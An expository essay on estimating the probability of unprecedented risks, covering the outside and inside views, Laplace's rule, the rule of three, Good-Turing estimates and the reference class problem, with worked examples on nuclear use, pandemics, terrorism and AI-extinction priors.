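# Forecasting unprecedented risks from theory and very few cases

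## What an unprecedented risk is, and two ways to estimate one

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm that has never happened, has happened only once, or has happened a few times in conditions very unlike today's. Examples include a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states and the loss of human control over advanced AI systems. Governments and researchers want to know how likely these harms are, partly because someone has to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

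Forecasters can estimate familiar risks by counting past cases. A car insurer, for example, sets premiums based on how often drivers of a given age in a given city have crashed. When there are few or no cases to count, forecasters can instead use theory, calculating an event's probability from what physics or biology implies about its causes. Most forecasts of unprecedented risks combine counting with theory, and forecasters use a good deal of personal judgment to decide how far to trust each.

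### What a probability means when something can happen only once

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two notions of probability. A frequentist defines probability as the rate at which an outcome occurs over many repetitions, while a Bayesian defines it as the strength of someone's belief that the outcome will occur. A forecast of a 3 percent chance of some catastrophe by 2100 can't be a rate over many versions of the century, since there is only one. A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability they assign before seeing a given piece of evidence, and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it in light of that evidence. The revised probability is called the posterior.

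Probability defined as frequency is hard to apply to single events. A coin tossed once comes up heads either 0 or 100 percent of the time, whatever its bias, and a coin never tossed has no frequency of heads. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. His view is consistent with frequentism, but it gives little help to a patient deciding about an operation.

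The Bayesian notion does apply to single events, and bets can define it precisely. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A person's degree of belief in the event is 0.3 if they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 30 cents. The prices they accept for different tickets also have to be consistent. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket on "the house will be ready by Christmas" and 60 cents for a ticket on "it won't be" has spent $1.10 to get back exactly one dollar, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is that only people who break those laws are open to a Dutch book.

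Only the price a person regards as fair matters, so nobody has to place the bets. Betting on a catastrophe would be silly anyway, because the winner might not be able to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain made a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, when he could not have collected the money.

Prices can be consistent with one another and still be badly wrong, so forecasts also need scoring. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, and lower is better. An election, a ceasefire and a house completion each happen once, but a person's forecasts of a few hundred such events can be scored together as a record. A good record requires calibration (events given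 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time) and resolution (events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't), the two components that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists. The method works poorly for very small probabilities. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero, a difference much smaller than the score on any ordinary question.

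### The outside view and the inside view

A couple planning to build their own house in New England want to know when they can move in. They estimate two months for the permit and foundation, three for the frame and roof, and three for wiring, plumbing and plaster, which adds up to eight months. This is an inside view, a forecast that starts from the details and causes of the case itself. If they also write down which jobs have to wait for which, so that they can calculate a finishing date, they have a small mechanistic model. A mechanistic model describes the causes that would produce an event in enough detail to calculate its probability or size. Many inside views contain no model. "Our plumber is very reliable" is about the case, but the couple can't calculate a date from it.

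The couple could instead ask how long other people's houses took. That would be an outside view, a forecast that starts from how often an event happened in similar past cases. That frequency is the base rate, and the cases the forecaster treats as similar enough to supply it are the reference class. If 40 out of 100 comparable houses took more than a year, the base rate for taking more than a year is 40 percent. When the question is "how long" rather than "whether", the forecaster starts from the class average instead.

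Here real figures exist. In the National Association of Home Builders' *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026), the average American single-family house finished in 2025 took 8.8 months, which makes the couple's plan look sensible. But houses that owners built for themselves took 14.3 months, and New England houses of all kinds took 13.5. Against either of those the plan looks far too short. (Which class to prefer is a dispute of its own.)

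*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), a paper on how people and organisations take risks, contrasts the inside view with the outside view. The outside view "essentially ignores the details of the case at hand" and uses the statistics of a class of similar cases. Kahneman and Lovallo blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, because it anchors the prediction to a plan.

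In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman traces the idea to one of his own projects. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down privately how much longer they would need, and their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. Fox had already known about these teams when he guessed roughly two years. The team finished the book eight years later.

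Kahneman's explanation is that the plan left out what nobody could foresee, such as divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each is unlikely, but there are many of them. With twenty independent possible mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Other teams' finishing times already include such delays, even though nobody has listed them, and this seems to be the main advantage of the outside view. Kahneman adds that the near-perfect estimate in his own case was a fluke. A well-chosen reference class should give only a roughly correct estimate.

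Planners have since made this approach routine. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, which starts from the outcomes of comparable projects. By 2005 the American Planning Association was encouraging planners to use it in addition to traditional methods.

The details of the case are used after the base rate, to adjust it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner recommend this order in their book *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Econlib's *outside first* (2015) reproduces. To guess whether the Renzetti family has a pet, a good forecaster first looks up the share of American households that own one, about 62 percent, and only then uses what they know about the Renzettis to move the figure up or down. The builders' averages don't include the wait for a permit, so the couple in New England would start at around 14 months and add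 time if they are still waiting for theirs. They should not add time for being amateurs, since the average for owner-built houses already includes that.

People now use both terms more loosely than they once did. Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, finds people using "outside view" for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and even a feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he objects that the other uses benefit from a good reputation that only reference classes have earned. He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, which rely on fewer and less similar cases. That distinction is hard to maintain for unprecedented risks, because a few loosely similar cases may be all there is. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people also confuse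 base rates with priors. A base rate is a count, but a prior can also come from a theory or a hunch.

### Three kinds of thin record

American builders finish hundreds of thousands of houses a year, so the couple's difficulty is choosing among large reference classes. For an unprecedented risk, the reference class has almost no cases, which can happen in three ways.

The record of past cases may be empty. For example, two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war, so the observed frequency is zero, but hardly anyone concludes that the probability is zero.

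The reference class may have only one member. For example, the United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and no country has used them in a war since. One case shows that such an event is possible but gives very little evidence of how often to expect it.

Or the class may have only a few members, which arose under different conditions. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. One of the four, in 1918, killed tens of millions of people, so the base rate for a pandemic of that severity is 25 percent. This figure is very coarse, because a class of four can only yield 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Conditions have also changed since 1918. Doctors then had no antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed the flu and no vaccine against the virus, but nobody could carry an infection across an ocean in half a day.

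Four risks illustrate how much the record and the theory can vary in quality.

Before the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes this as apparently the first mechanism of global catastrophe that anyone seriously investigated. The physicists had no past nuclear explosions to count, but they could calculate from physics. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, the physicist Emil Konopinski demonstrates that such a reaction could not happen, and Enrico Fermi still jokingly takes bets on it hours before the test. According to Kent, the written analysis by Konopinski and his co-authors concluded only that such a reaction was unreasonable to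 expect, and gave no probability.

New pathogens have a much richer record, but it consists mostly of small outbreaks, with few pandemics. A forecaster therefore has to extrapolate from the small outbreaks to estimate the risk of a pandemic.

A climate tipping point is a threshold of warming beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, shifts into a different state and does not easily shift back. Abrupt changes of this kind happened in the distant past, but the planet then had different ice cover and no industrial emissions. Climate models are based on well-tested physics but give different estimates of where the thresholds lie.

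AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, has never happened, and there is no agreed theory of it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried reference classes ranging from what humans did to other large animals to the rate of defects in consumer products. His priors for human extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these classes. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of how people forecast the arrival of AI with broadly human-level abilities, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no resolved forecasts to check calibration against.

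### Few cases and untested theories

If a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the probability of fifty years without one is about 61 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99.5 percent. Fifty years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising in either case, so counting past catastrophes over that period does little to distinguish two risks that differ a hundredfold.

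Theory can do much better than this if someone has been able to test it. Without a test, the answer depends on whatever numbers the forecaster puts in. Beard and colleagues point to two estimates of the probability that laboratory research on more dangerous influenza viruses would lead to a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of biosecurity, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. In most of science, new evidence corrects a poor prior, but Beard and colleagues note that the prior keeps a disproportionate influence where evidence is sparse.

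The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. They accept probability estimates for asteroid impacts because thousands of small impacts are on record and a physical model relates an impact's energy to its frequency. They find neither a usable reference class nor a usable theory for extinction from AI, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

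This is a fair criticism of numbers given without reasoning. But Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that uniqueness is a matter of degree, with coin tosses at one end, car accidents a little further along, and the collapse of the Soviet Union well beyond both. So a poorly matched reference class may still narrow the range of estimates somewhat, even when it can't give a single figure. A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as small. A forecaster who explains how they reached a number at least gives other people reasoning they can criticize.

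There is no settled method yet for combining the evidence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) list three sources of evidence for models of AI risk: experiments, historical data and expert judgment. They think combining all three will be desirable, and they list finding a principled way to do so as an open problem.

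## Estimating a rate from zero events or one

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Over the 81 years to late 2026, dividing events by years gives a yearly risk of zero. To get a more believable estimate, a forecaster has to add something to the record. The standard additions are small, but they largely determine the estimate when the record contains no events.

### Laplace's rule of succession

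Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer assumes that the event has the same unknown chance p in every trial (in this section, every year). It also assumes a uniform prior, which means that p is as likely to lie between 0 and 1 percent as between 50 and 51 percent. Under these assumptions, the chance of an event in the next trial after k events in n trials is (k+1)/(n+2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

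One derivation needs no calculus. Suppose a marker lands at random on a line one metre long, p metres from the left end. Then n balls land at random on the same line, and each counts as an event if it lands to the left of the marker, which has chance p. The marker and the balls divide the line into n+2 gaps. Because they all landed at random in the same way, the next ball is equally likely to fall into any gap. If k balls lie to the left of the marker, so do k+1 gaps, and the chance that the next ball is an event is (k+1)/(n+2).

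For nuclear weapons, zero attacks in 81 years gives an estimate of 1/83, or 1.2 percent a year. A forecaster would get the same figure by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without, and dividing attacks by years.

Statisticians call the uniform prior "noninformative" because it is supposed to express no opinion about p. Harold Jeffreys proposed one alternative, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. He designed it so that the answer would not depend on whether someone writes the risk as a probability, as odds or on some other scale. His prior adds half an event and half a non-event to the data, so the formula becomes (k+0.5)/(n+1). For 81 years without an event, the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent, about half of Laplace's figure.

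With plenty of events, the choice of prior would hardly matter. If countries had used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 81 years, Laplace's rule would give 25.3 percent and Jeffreys's 25.0. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that priors which disagree as much as these do when there are no events can't really be noninformative. They also point out that these priors put half their weight on values of p above 50 percent, which almost nobody believes about a rare event. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer the uniform prior among the noninformative ones, but it too puts half its weight above 50 percent.

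### An upper bound in place of an estimate

A forecaster can avoid choosing a prior by asking how high the yearly risk of nuclear use could be before 81 years without it became surprising. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without an event is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For nuclear use, this "rule of three" gives an upper bound of 3.7 percent a year. If the true risk were higher, 81 years would pass without nuclear use less than 5 percent of the time.

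Doctors often use the rule. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths, but only for series of more than 30 cases.

The upper bound from the rule of three is easy to mistake for an estimate. Winkler and colleagues discuss a dye for X-ray imaging that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye that causes none in its first 167. The rule puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's known risk, although nothing suggests that the new one is worse. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulatory guidance favours the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials, and this can overstate how often some of them occur.

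A high estimate of a rate can be less cautious than a low one. Overestimating a test's false-positive rate, for example, makes a person who tests positive seem less likely to be ill. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives. To work out whether she was ill, her father needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000, and using that limit as the rate gives Casey a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the rate was 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3 percent chance.

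### Whether to count 1945

These figures leave out the one year in which a country did use nuclear weapons. Counting it gives one event in 82 years, which doubles the estimate from Laplace's rule to 2/84, or 2.4 percent, and triples the estimate from Jeffreys's to 1.5/83, or 1.8 percent.

There is reason to doubt that 1945 should count. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, consider pandemics that killed more than 3 percent of the world's population. Wikipedia's list had three, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If the record starts at the Antonine Plague because it is the first on the list, the record is certain to include at least one pandemic, however rare such pandemics are. That first pandemic therefore provides no evidence about the rate, so Sevilla and Erdil count only the later ones. Leaving out 1945 for the same reason brings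 the estimated yearly risk of nuclear use back to about 1.2 percent.

Whether this applies to nuclear weapons depends on why the record begins in 1945. A forecaster who starts there because of Hiroshima should leave Hiroshima out. But the Trinity test took place three weeks earlier, and a forecaster could reasonably start the record there whatever happened next, since nobody could have used a nuclear weapon before one existed. On that reasoning the attacks are a real observation and 2.4 percent stands. This seems the better reading, although 1945 may deserve less weight for a different reason: only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate. (The quiet years may be a biased sample too, since a large enough nuclear war would have left fewer people to count them.)

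### What counts as a trial

The choice of a year as the trial is arbitrary, and the forecaster could have used a month instead. Under Laplace's rule, after n trials without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m trials is m/(n+m+1). The chance of no event is (n+1)/(n+2) in the first of those m trials, (n+2)/(n+3) in the second if the first had none, and so on. When these chances are multiplied, each denominator cancels with the next numerator, which leaves (n+1)/(n+m+1) as the chance of no event in all m trials.

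At the end of 1946, after one year without nuclear use, a forecaster using yearly trials would set n and m to 1 and estimate the risk for 1947 at 1/3, or 33 percent. With monthly trials, n and m are both 12, and the estimate is 12/25, or 48 percent. The estimates differ only because of their priors. A uniform prior on the yearly chance implies a 50 percent risk of nuclear use in the first year, while a uniform prior on the monthly chance implies 92 percent.

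With 81 years of data by the end of 2026, the choice between yearly and monthly trials hardly matters. The risk for 2027 is 1.20 percent with yearly trials and 1.22 percent with monthly ones.

Sevilla and Erdil remove the dependence on the unit of time by treating time as continuous and starting from a prior that is the same whether time is measured in days or centuries. After T years without an event, their formula gives a chance of t/(T+t) of at least one event in the next t years. For nuclear use, that is 1.2 percent for the next year and 11 percent for the next ten. When no events have occurred, their prior alone gives the absurd answer that none ever will, so they add one imaginary event. They warn that this addition makes the formula too pessimistic about rare disasters when the record is short. After one year without an event, for example, it gives a 50 percent chance of at least one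 in the next year.

To test Laplace's rule in practice, Sempere collected 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* and treated each year since a conjecture was posed as a failed trial. Using the rule, he predicted with 90 percent confidence that mathematicians would settle between 6 and 16 of them within three years. One commenter objected that the conjectures' chances are correlated, so the result would be closer to one observation than to 206. A good result would also be weak evidence that the rule works on other subjects. Another commenter noted that the same logic would do very badly on human life expectancy.

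### Choosing the starting probability

Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's both give the very first trial a 50 percent chance of producing the event. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows why this is a problem when estimating when researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. If each year since the field began in 1956 is a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91 percent chance of AGI within ten years. That starting estimate was so much too high that the rule's estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure.

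Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, the estimate after n trials without an event is 1/(N + n/v). The estimate falls faster when v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, is smaller. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule when v is 1 and Jeffreys's when v is 0.5. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some general knowledge about how hard such things are but no details of the case.

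Here is what the formula gives for nuclear use, with v set to 1:

| Risk assumed for the first year | Yearly risk after 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% |

Someone who started with an estimate of 1 in 10 ends up almost exactly at the estimate Laplace's rule gives, while someone who started at 1 in 1,000 barely changes theirs. A record with no events can't distinguish a low risk from a very low one, so anyone who thinks the yearly risk of nuclear use is far below 1 percent must get most of that confidence from something other than that record.

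Davidson favours values of v between 0.5 and 1. With v at 0.1, fifty failures would cut an estimate of 1 in 100 to 1 in 600. Davidson finds this change much too large, because fifty failures in a row are not surprising when the chance of success is 1 in 100. Winkler and colleagues' treatment of the new dye shows that a sensible-looking prior can have the same effect. They chose a prior centred on the old dye's risk of 0.15 percent, with a 95 percent chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75 percent. This prior amounts to only 0.042 virtual successes. The 167 patients without a reaction therefore cut the estimate sevenfold, to 0.022 percent, even though such a run would happen 78 percent of the time if the new dye were as risky as the old one.

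For AGI, Davidson estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes. Davidson considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant class, and it suggested a probability between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. Mathematical conjectures suggested about 1 in 170 a year. They had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Davidson settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as the central value. This gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

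The estimate still depends on what counts as a trial. Changing from years to months no longer makes a difference, because the forecaster can fix the chance of success over, say, the first twenty years and calculate the chance per trial for any unit of time. But Davidson also tried counting researchers' working years, or growth in the computing power used to develop AI, as trials. Both were growing fast, so the period to 2036 would contain far more trials than a count of calendar years would give, and the central estimate rose to 8 percent for researchers and 15 percent for computing power. Davidson's overall estimate, which used weights chosen by intuition, was about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

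One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, thinks the approach is useless because a "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined and can't have a sensible probability. Setting the probability over a longer period partly answers this objection, since the forecaster no longer has to imagine one particular year. But the probability is still a judgment, and so is the choice of reference classes behind it. Davidson's method makes those judgments visible, which is better than hiding them inside a uniform prior. The method deliberately leaves out how close researchers seem to be to AGI, so Davidson offers the result as a starting point for people to update.

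### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some feared events have smaller versions that are common enough to count. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, nearly six times as many as the next largest attack in the database used in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013). Clauset and Woodard used only the other attacks to estimate how likely an attack of that size had been between 1968 and 2007.

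Their database held 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Deaths in these 994 attacks roughly follow a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor, here about 25. Extending this pattern gives each of the 994 attacks about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. The expected number of such attacks is then 994/2,600, or about 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32 percent.

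This simple version treats the curve as known exactly. For their main estimates, Clauset and Woodard removed the 2001 attack from the data, redrew the remaining attacks at random thousands of times and fitted a new curve each time. They also tried two other curves that thin out faster at the high end. The power law gave a probability of 30 or 35 percent for an attack on the scale of 2001, depending on where they started the curve, and the other curves gave 19 and 11 percent. They could not determine from statistical tests which curve was right. The historical probability was therefore roughly 11 to 35 percent, which is too high to call the attack a freak event.

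Using different data, or dividing it differently, widens the range. A second database gave 53 percent, and fitting each type of weapon separately gave 56 percent. For attacks in rich countries alone, Clauset and Woodard got 3 percent when they fitted all the attacks and 23 percent when they fitted only those with at least ten deaths. On simulated data with a hundred or more events, their method's errors were only a few percent. But they had generated that data from a power law, so the test shows only that the method works when a power law is the right curve.

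A forecast also requires an estimate of how many attacks will occur. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack as large as 9/11 if the world continued to see about 2,000 deadly attacks a year. At 400 a year the chance was 4 to 12 percent, and at 10,000 it was 64 to 94 percent. Uncertainty about the number of attacks affected the forecast more than uncertainty about the curve fitted to their sizes.

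The method fails if large events have different causes from small ones, because small events are then weak evidence about large ones. Forecasters can't apply it directly to nuclear use, since there are no small nuclear attacks to count. They could fit a curve to the death tolls of conventional wars and extend it, but they would have to assume that nuclear weapons change nothing about how wars grow. Nuclear weapons might make wars far deadlier or frighten leaders into stopping early, and the curve contains no information about either effect.

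### The chance that the next event is of a new kind

The Good-Turing estimate gives the probability that the next event will be of a kind nobody has seen before, whereas Clauset and Woodard's method estimates how large the next event could be. Alan Turing devised the estimate while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details, according to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025).

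The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a military has logged 40 false alarms in its missile-warning system, and six causes, such as a flock of birds or a faulty chip, appear only once. The chance that the next false alarm will have a new cause is then about 6/40, or 15 percent. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) derives the formula by removing each case in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the rest. In this example, the cause would be missing from the other 39 alarms only for the six alarms whose causes appear once, so six of the 40 would have had a new cause.

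*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the same reasoning to estimate how often a deployed machine learning system will encounter conditions for which it had too little data.

The estimate is rough when cases are few. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n, where n is the number of cases. For 40 alarms, that means a typical error of up to 12 percentage points on an estimate of 15 percent. The method is useless for nuclear attacks. The estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is zero if Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as the same kind, because then no kind has occurred exactly once, and 100 percent if they count as two different kinds.

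When the chance of seeing something new is very small, more data may not be enough to estimate it accurately. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can reliably estimate this chance to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how common the various kinds are. The Good-Turing estimator can achieve that accuracy when there is a long tail of rare kinds, as with words in a language, but it can fail when the probabilities of rarer kinds fall quickly toward zero.

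It also applies only to the next case. A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear over a longer run of cases. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that it performs well until the new cases outnumber the old ones, but can then become unstable. A log of 40 alarms can therefore support a forecast about the next 40, but probably not the next 400. Both formulas assume that future alarms come from the same mix of causes as past ones, so a new warning system would make the old log a poor guide. Neither formula estimates how bad a new kind would be. The 15 percent includes both a harmless glitch that an officer dismisses in a minute and one that convinces a government it is under attack.

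## Choosing a reference class when nothing quite fits

A forecaster has to decide which events to count before using any of these formulas. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an invented case. Suppose that nine in ten English people who move to Madeira end up worse off, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from moving there. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, and neither gives the rate for English people with tuberculosis.

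Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes, an event's frequency differs from one class to another, and the frequencies alone don't show which class to use. Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule works for an English tuberculosis patient in Madeira if doctors have followed a few hundred such patients there. If they have followed only three, the forecaster needs a wider class and has to choose between English people and tuberculosis patients. For an unprecedented risk, the narrowest class contains no past cases, and the forecaster could widen it by dropping any one of the event's properties.

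The reference class problem remains even if we treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has its own version of the problem. A Bayesian may start from any consistent beliefs but still needs a reason to start from one frequency rather than another. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that the hard question in medicine is which objective facts should constrain a belief about one patient.

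People who make many predictions at once can partly avoid the reference class problem. A hospital with thousands of patients, for example, can check which groupings predict well overall. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small in such settings, though they can't solve it for an individual case, which is all that forecasters of unprecedented risks have.

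### Classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff's priors for human extinction from AI by 2070, which run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, show how much the choice can matter. These are his figures for extinction within fifty years:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 67% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
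| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Deaths caused by AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Other proposed causes of extinction | 0.005% | 0.056% |

The rows are calculated in very different ways. For other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, he used published estimates. For inventions, he counted those that he thought would have looked capable of ending humanity. None of them ended it, so he applied Jeffreys's prior. This gives 0.5/10, or 5 percent, if he groups the inventions into nine broad categories, and 0.6 percent if he counts about 80 inventions separately. The estimate changes eightfold depending only on how he groups them.

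Product defects give an even wider range of estimates. Manufacturers recalled 58.5 percent of car models in his data within fifty years of production, but he puts the chance of dying from recalled meat at about 2 in 10 billion. Either could be the right comparison, depending on how bad a defect in an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. For deaths from existing AI systems, he fitted curves to a handful of incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths. None of the curves passed a test of fit, and he considers this reference class uninformative about extinction.

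He chose the weights by intuition, giving the most to the species class, then to other proposed causes of extinction, and much less to the rest. The overall average over fifty years is 3.75 percent with the arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent with the geometric mean, which gives very low figures much more influence. He doesn't explain how he got the two ends of his range, but the upper end seems to come from the species class. There he multiplies the highest figure, 67 percent, by a 25 percent chance that AI could do enough computing in ten years to match what humans did before those extinctions, which gives about 1 in 6.

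Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, and these averages were much higher, at 16 to 26 percent. One reason is that he counted governments and companies as superhuman intelligences, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets. But an expected share is different from a probability, because 20 percent could mean that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy, which might be harmless, or that it has a one in five chance of running everything.

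### Humans as the only strong case

The species class has the highest average and the most weight, so it affects the result more than any other class. It puts numbers on a familiar argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on machines in the same way.

About half of all species of megafauna (large animals such as mammoths) and about two-thirds of the genera died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no other species whose arrival had such an effect, so he also calculates the average effect per species in wider groups that include humans. Averaging over the eight great ape species reduces the 50 percent to 6.25 percent, and averaging over the roughly 450 primate species reduces it to 0.11 percent.

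The same extinctions thus support estimates that differ 450-fold, and more fossils wouldn't narrow the gap. The choice between the estimates depends on whether other apes count as cases where the same thing could have happened but didn't. Freitas-Groff cites a remark by Joe Carlsmith, who has written on the risk from power-seeking AI, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled whether mice survive. Perhaps intelligence confers that kind of power only above some threshold, in which case an average over apes is badly misleading about anything above it.

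The dozens of extinct genera amount to a single trial of what happens when a far more capable intelligence appears, because they all died out after the spread of one species. With one event in one trial, Laplace's rule gives 67 percent for the next trial, but the underlying rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 16 and 99 percent. Even that range assumes that the case was chosen without regard to its outcome. If forecasters chose humans because of the damage humans did, the case has the same defect as a record of pandemics that starts with a pandemic. The best defence of the choice is that humans would be the obvious comparison for AGI even if they had harmed nothing, since no other species has general intelligence.

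A single case can prove that something is possible, and its details can also be informative. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80 percent of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where many animals had evolved alongside them. The comparison is imperfect because climate change explains some of the losses, especially in Eurasia. Still, it suggests that the speed of arrival matters, and a forecaster can use that without treating 67 percent as a probability.

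### Counting human catastrophes instead

A forecaster could count only what has happened to people, not other animals. Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters include eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, which implies about a 2 percent chance of such an event each year. Events ten times as deadly are roughly a tenth as frequent, so the chance of one that kills 10 percent of humanity is about 0.2 percent a year, or 5 percent over 25 years. Extending this pattern to the death of everyone would give about a 1 percent chance over fifty years from all causes combined, but that estimate deserves little trust because nothing since 1500 comes close to that size.

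These rates are a useful check on forecasts of very large disasters in general, but they are harder to apply to AI because all eleven events were wars, famines or epidemics. If AI belongs with other new technologies, the record is reassuring, since no invention has yet caused a catastrophe of this size by itself. But AI systems can copy themselves like pathogens and act in coordinated groups like armies, and epidemics and wars make up much of the list. The forecaster has to decide which resemblance matters before applying the rates to AI.

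### Borrowing from related classes

Statisticians often combine a small, closely matched class with a large, loosely matched one instead of choosing between them. In a method called partial pooling, they estimate the rate for the small class and move that estimate toward the average of related classes. They move it further when the small class has fewer cases and when the related classes are more alike.

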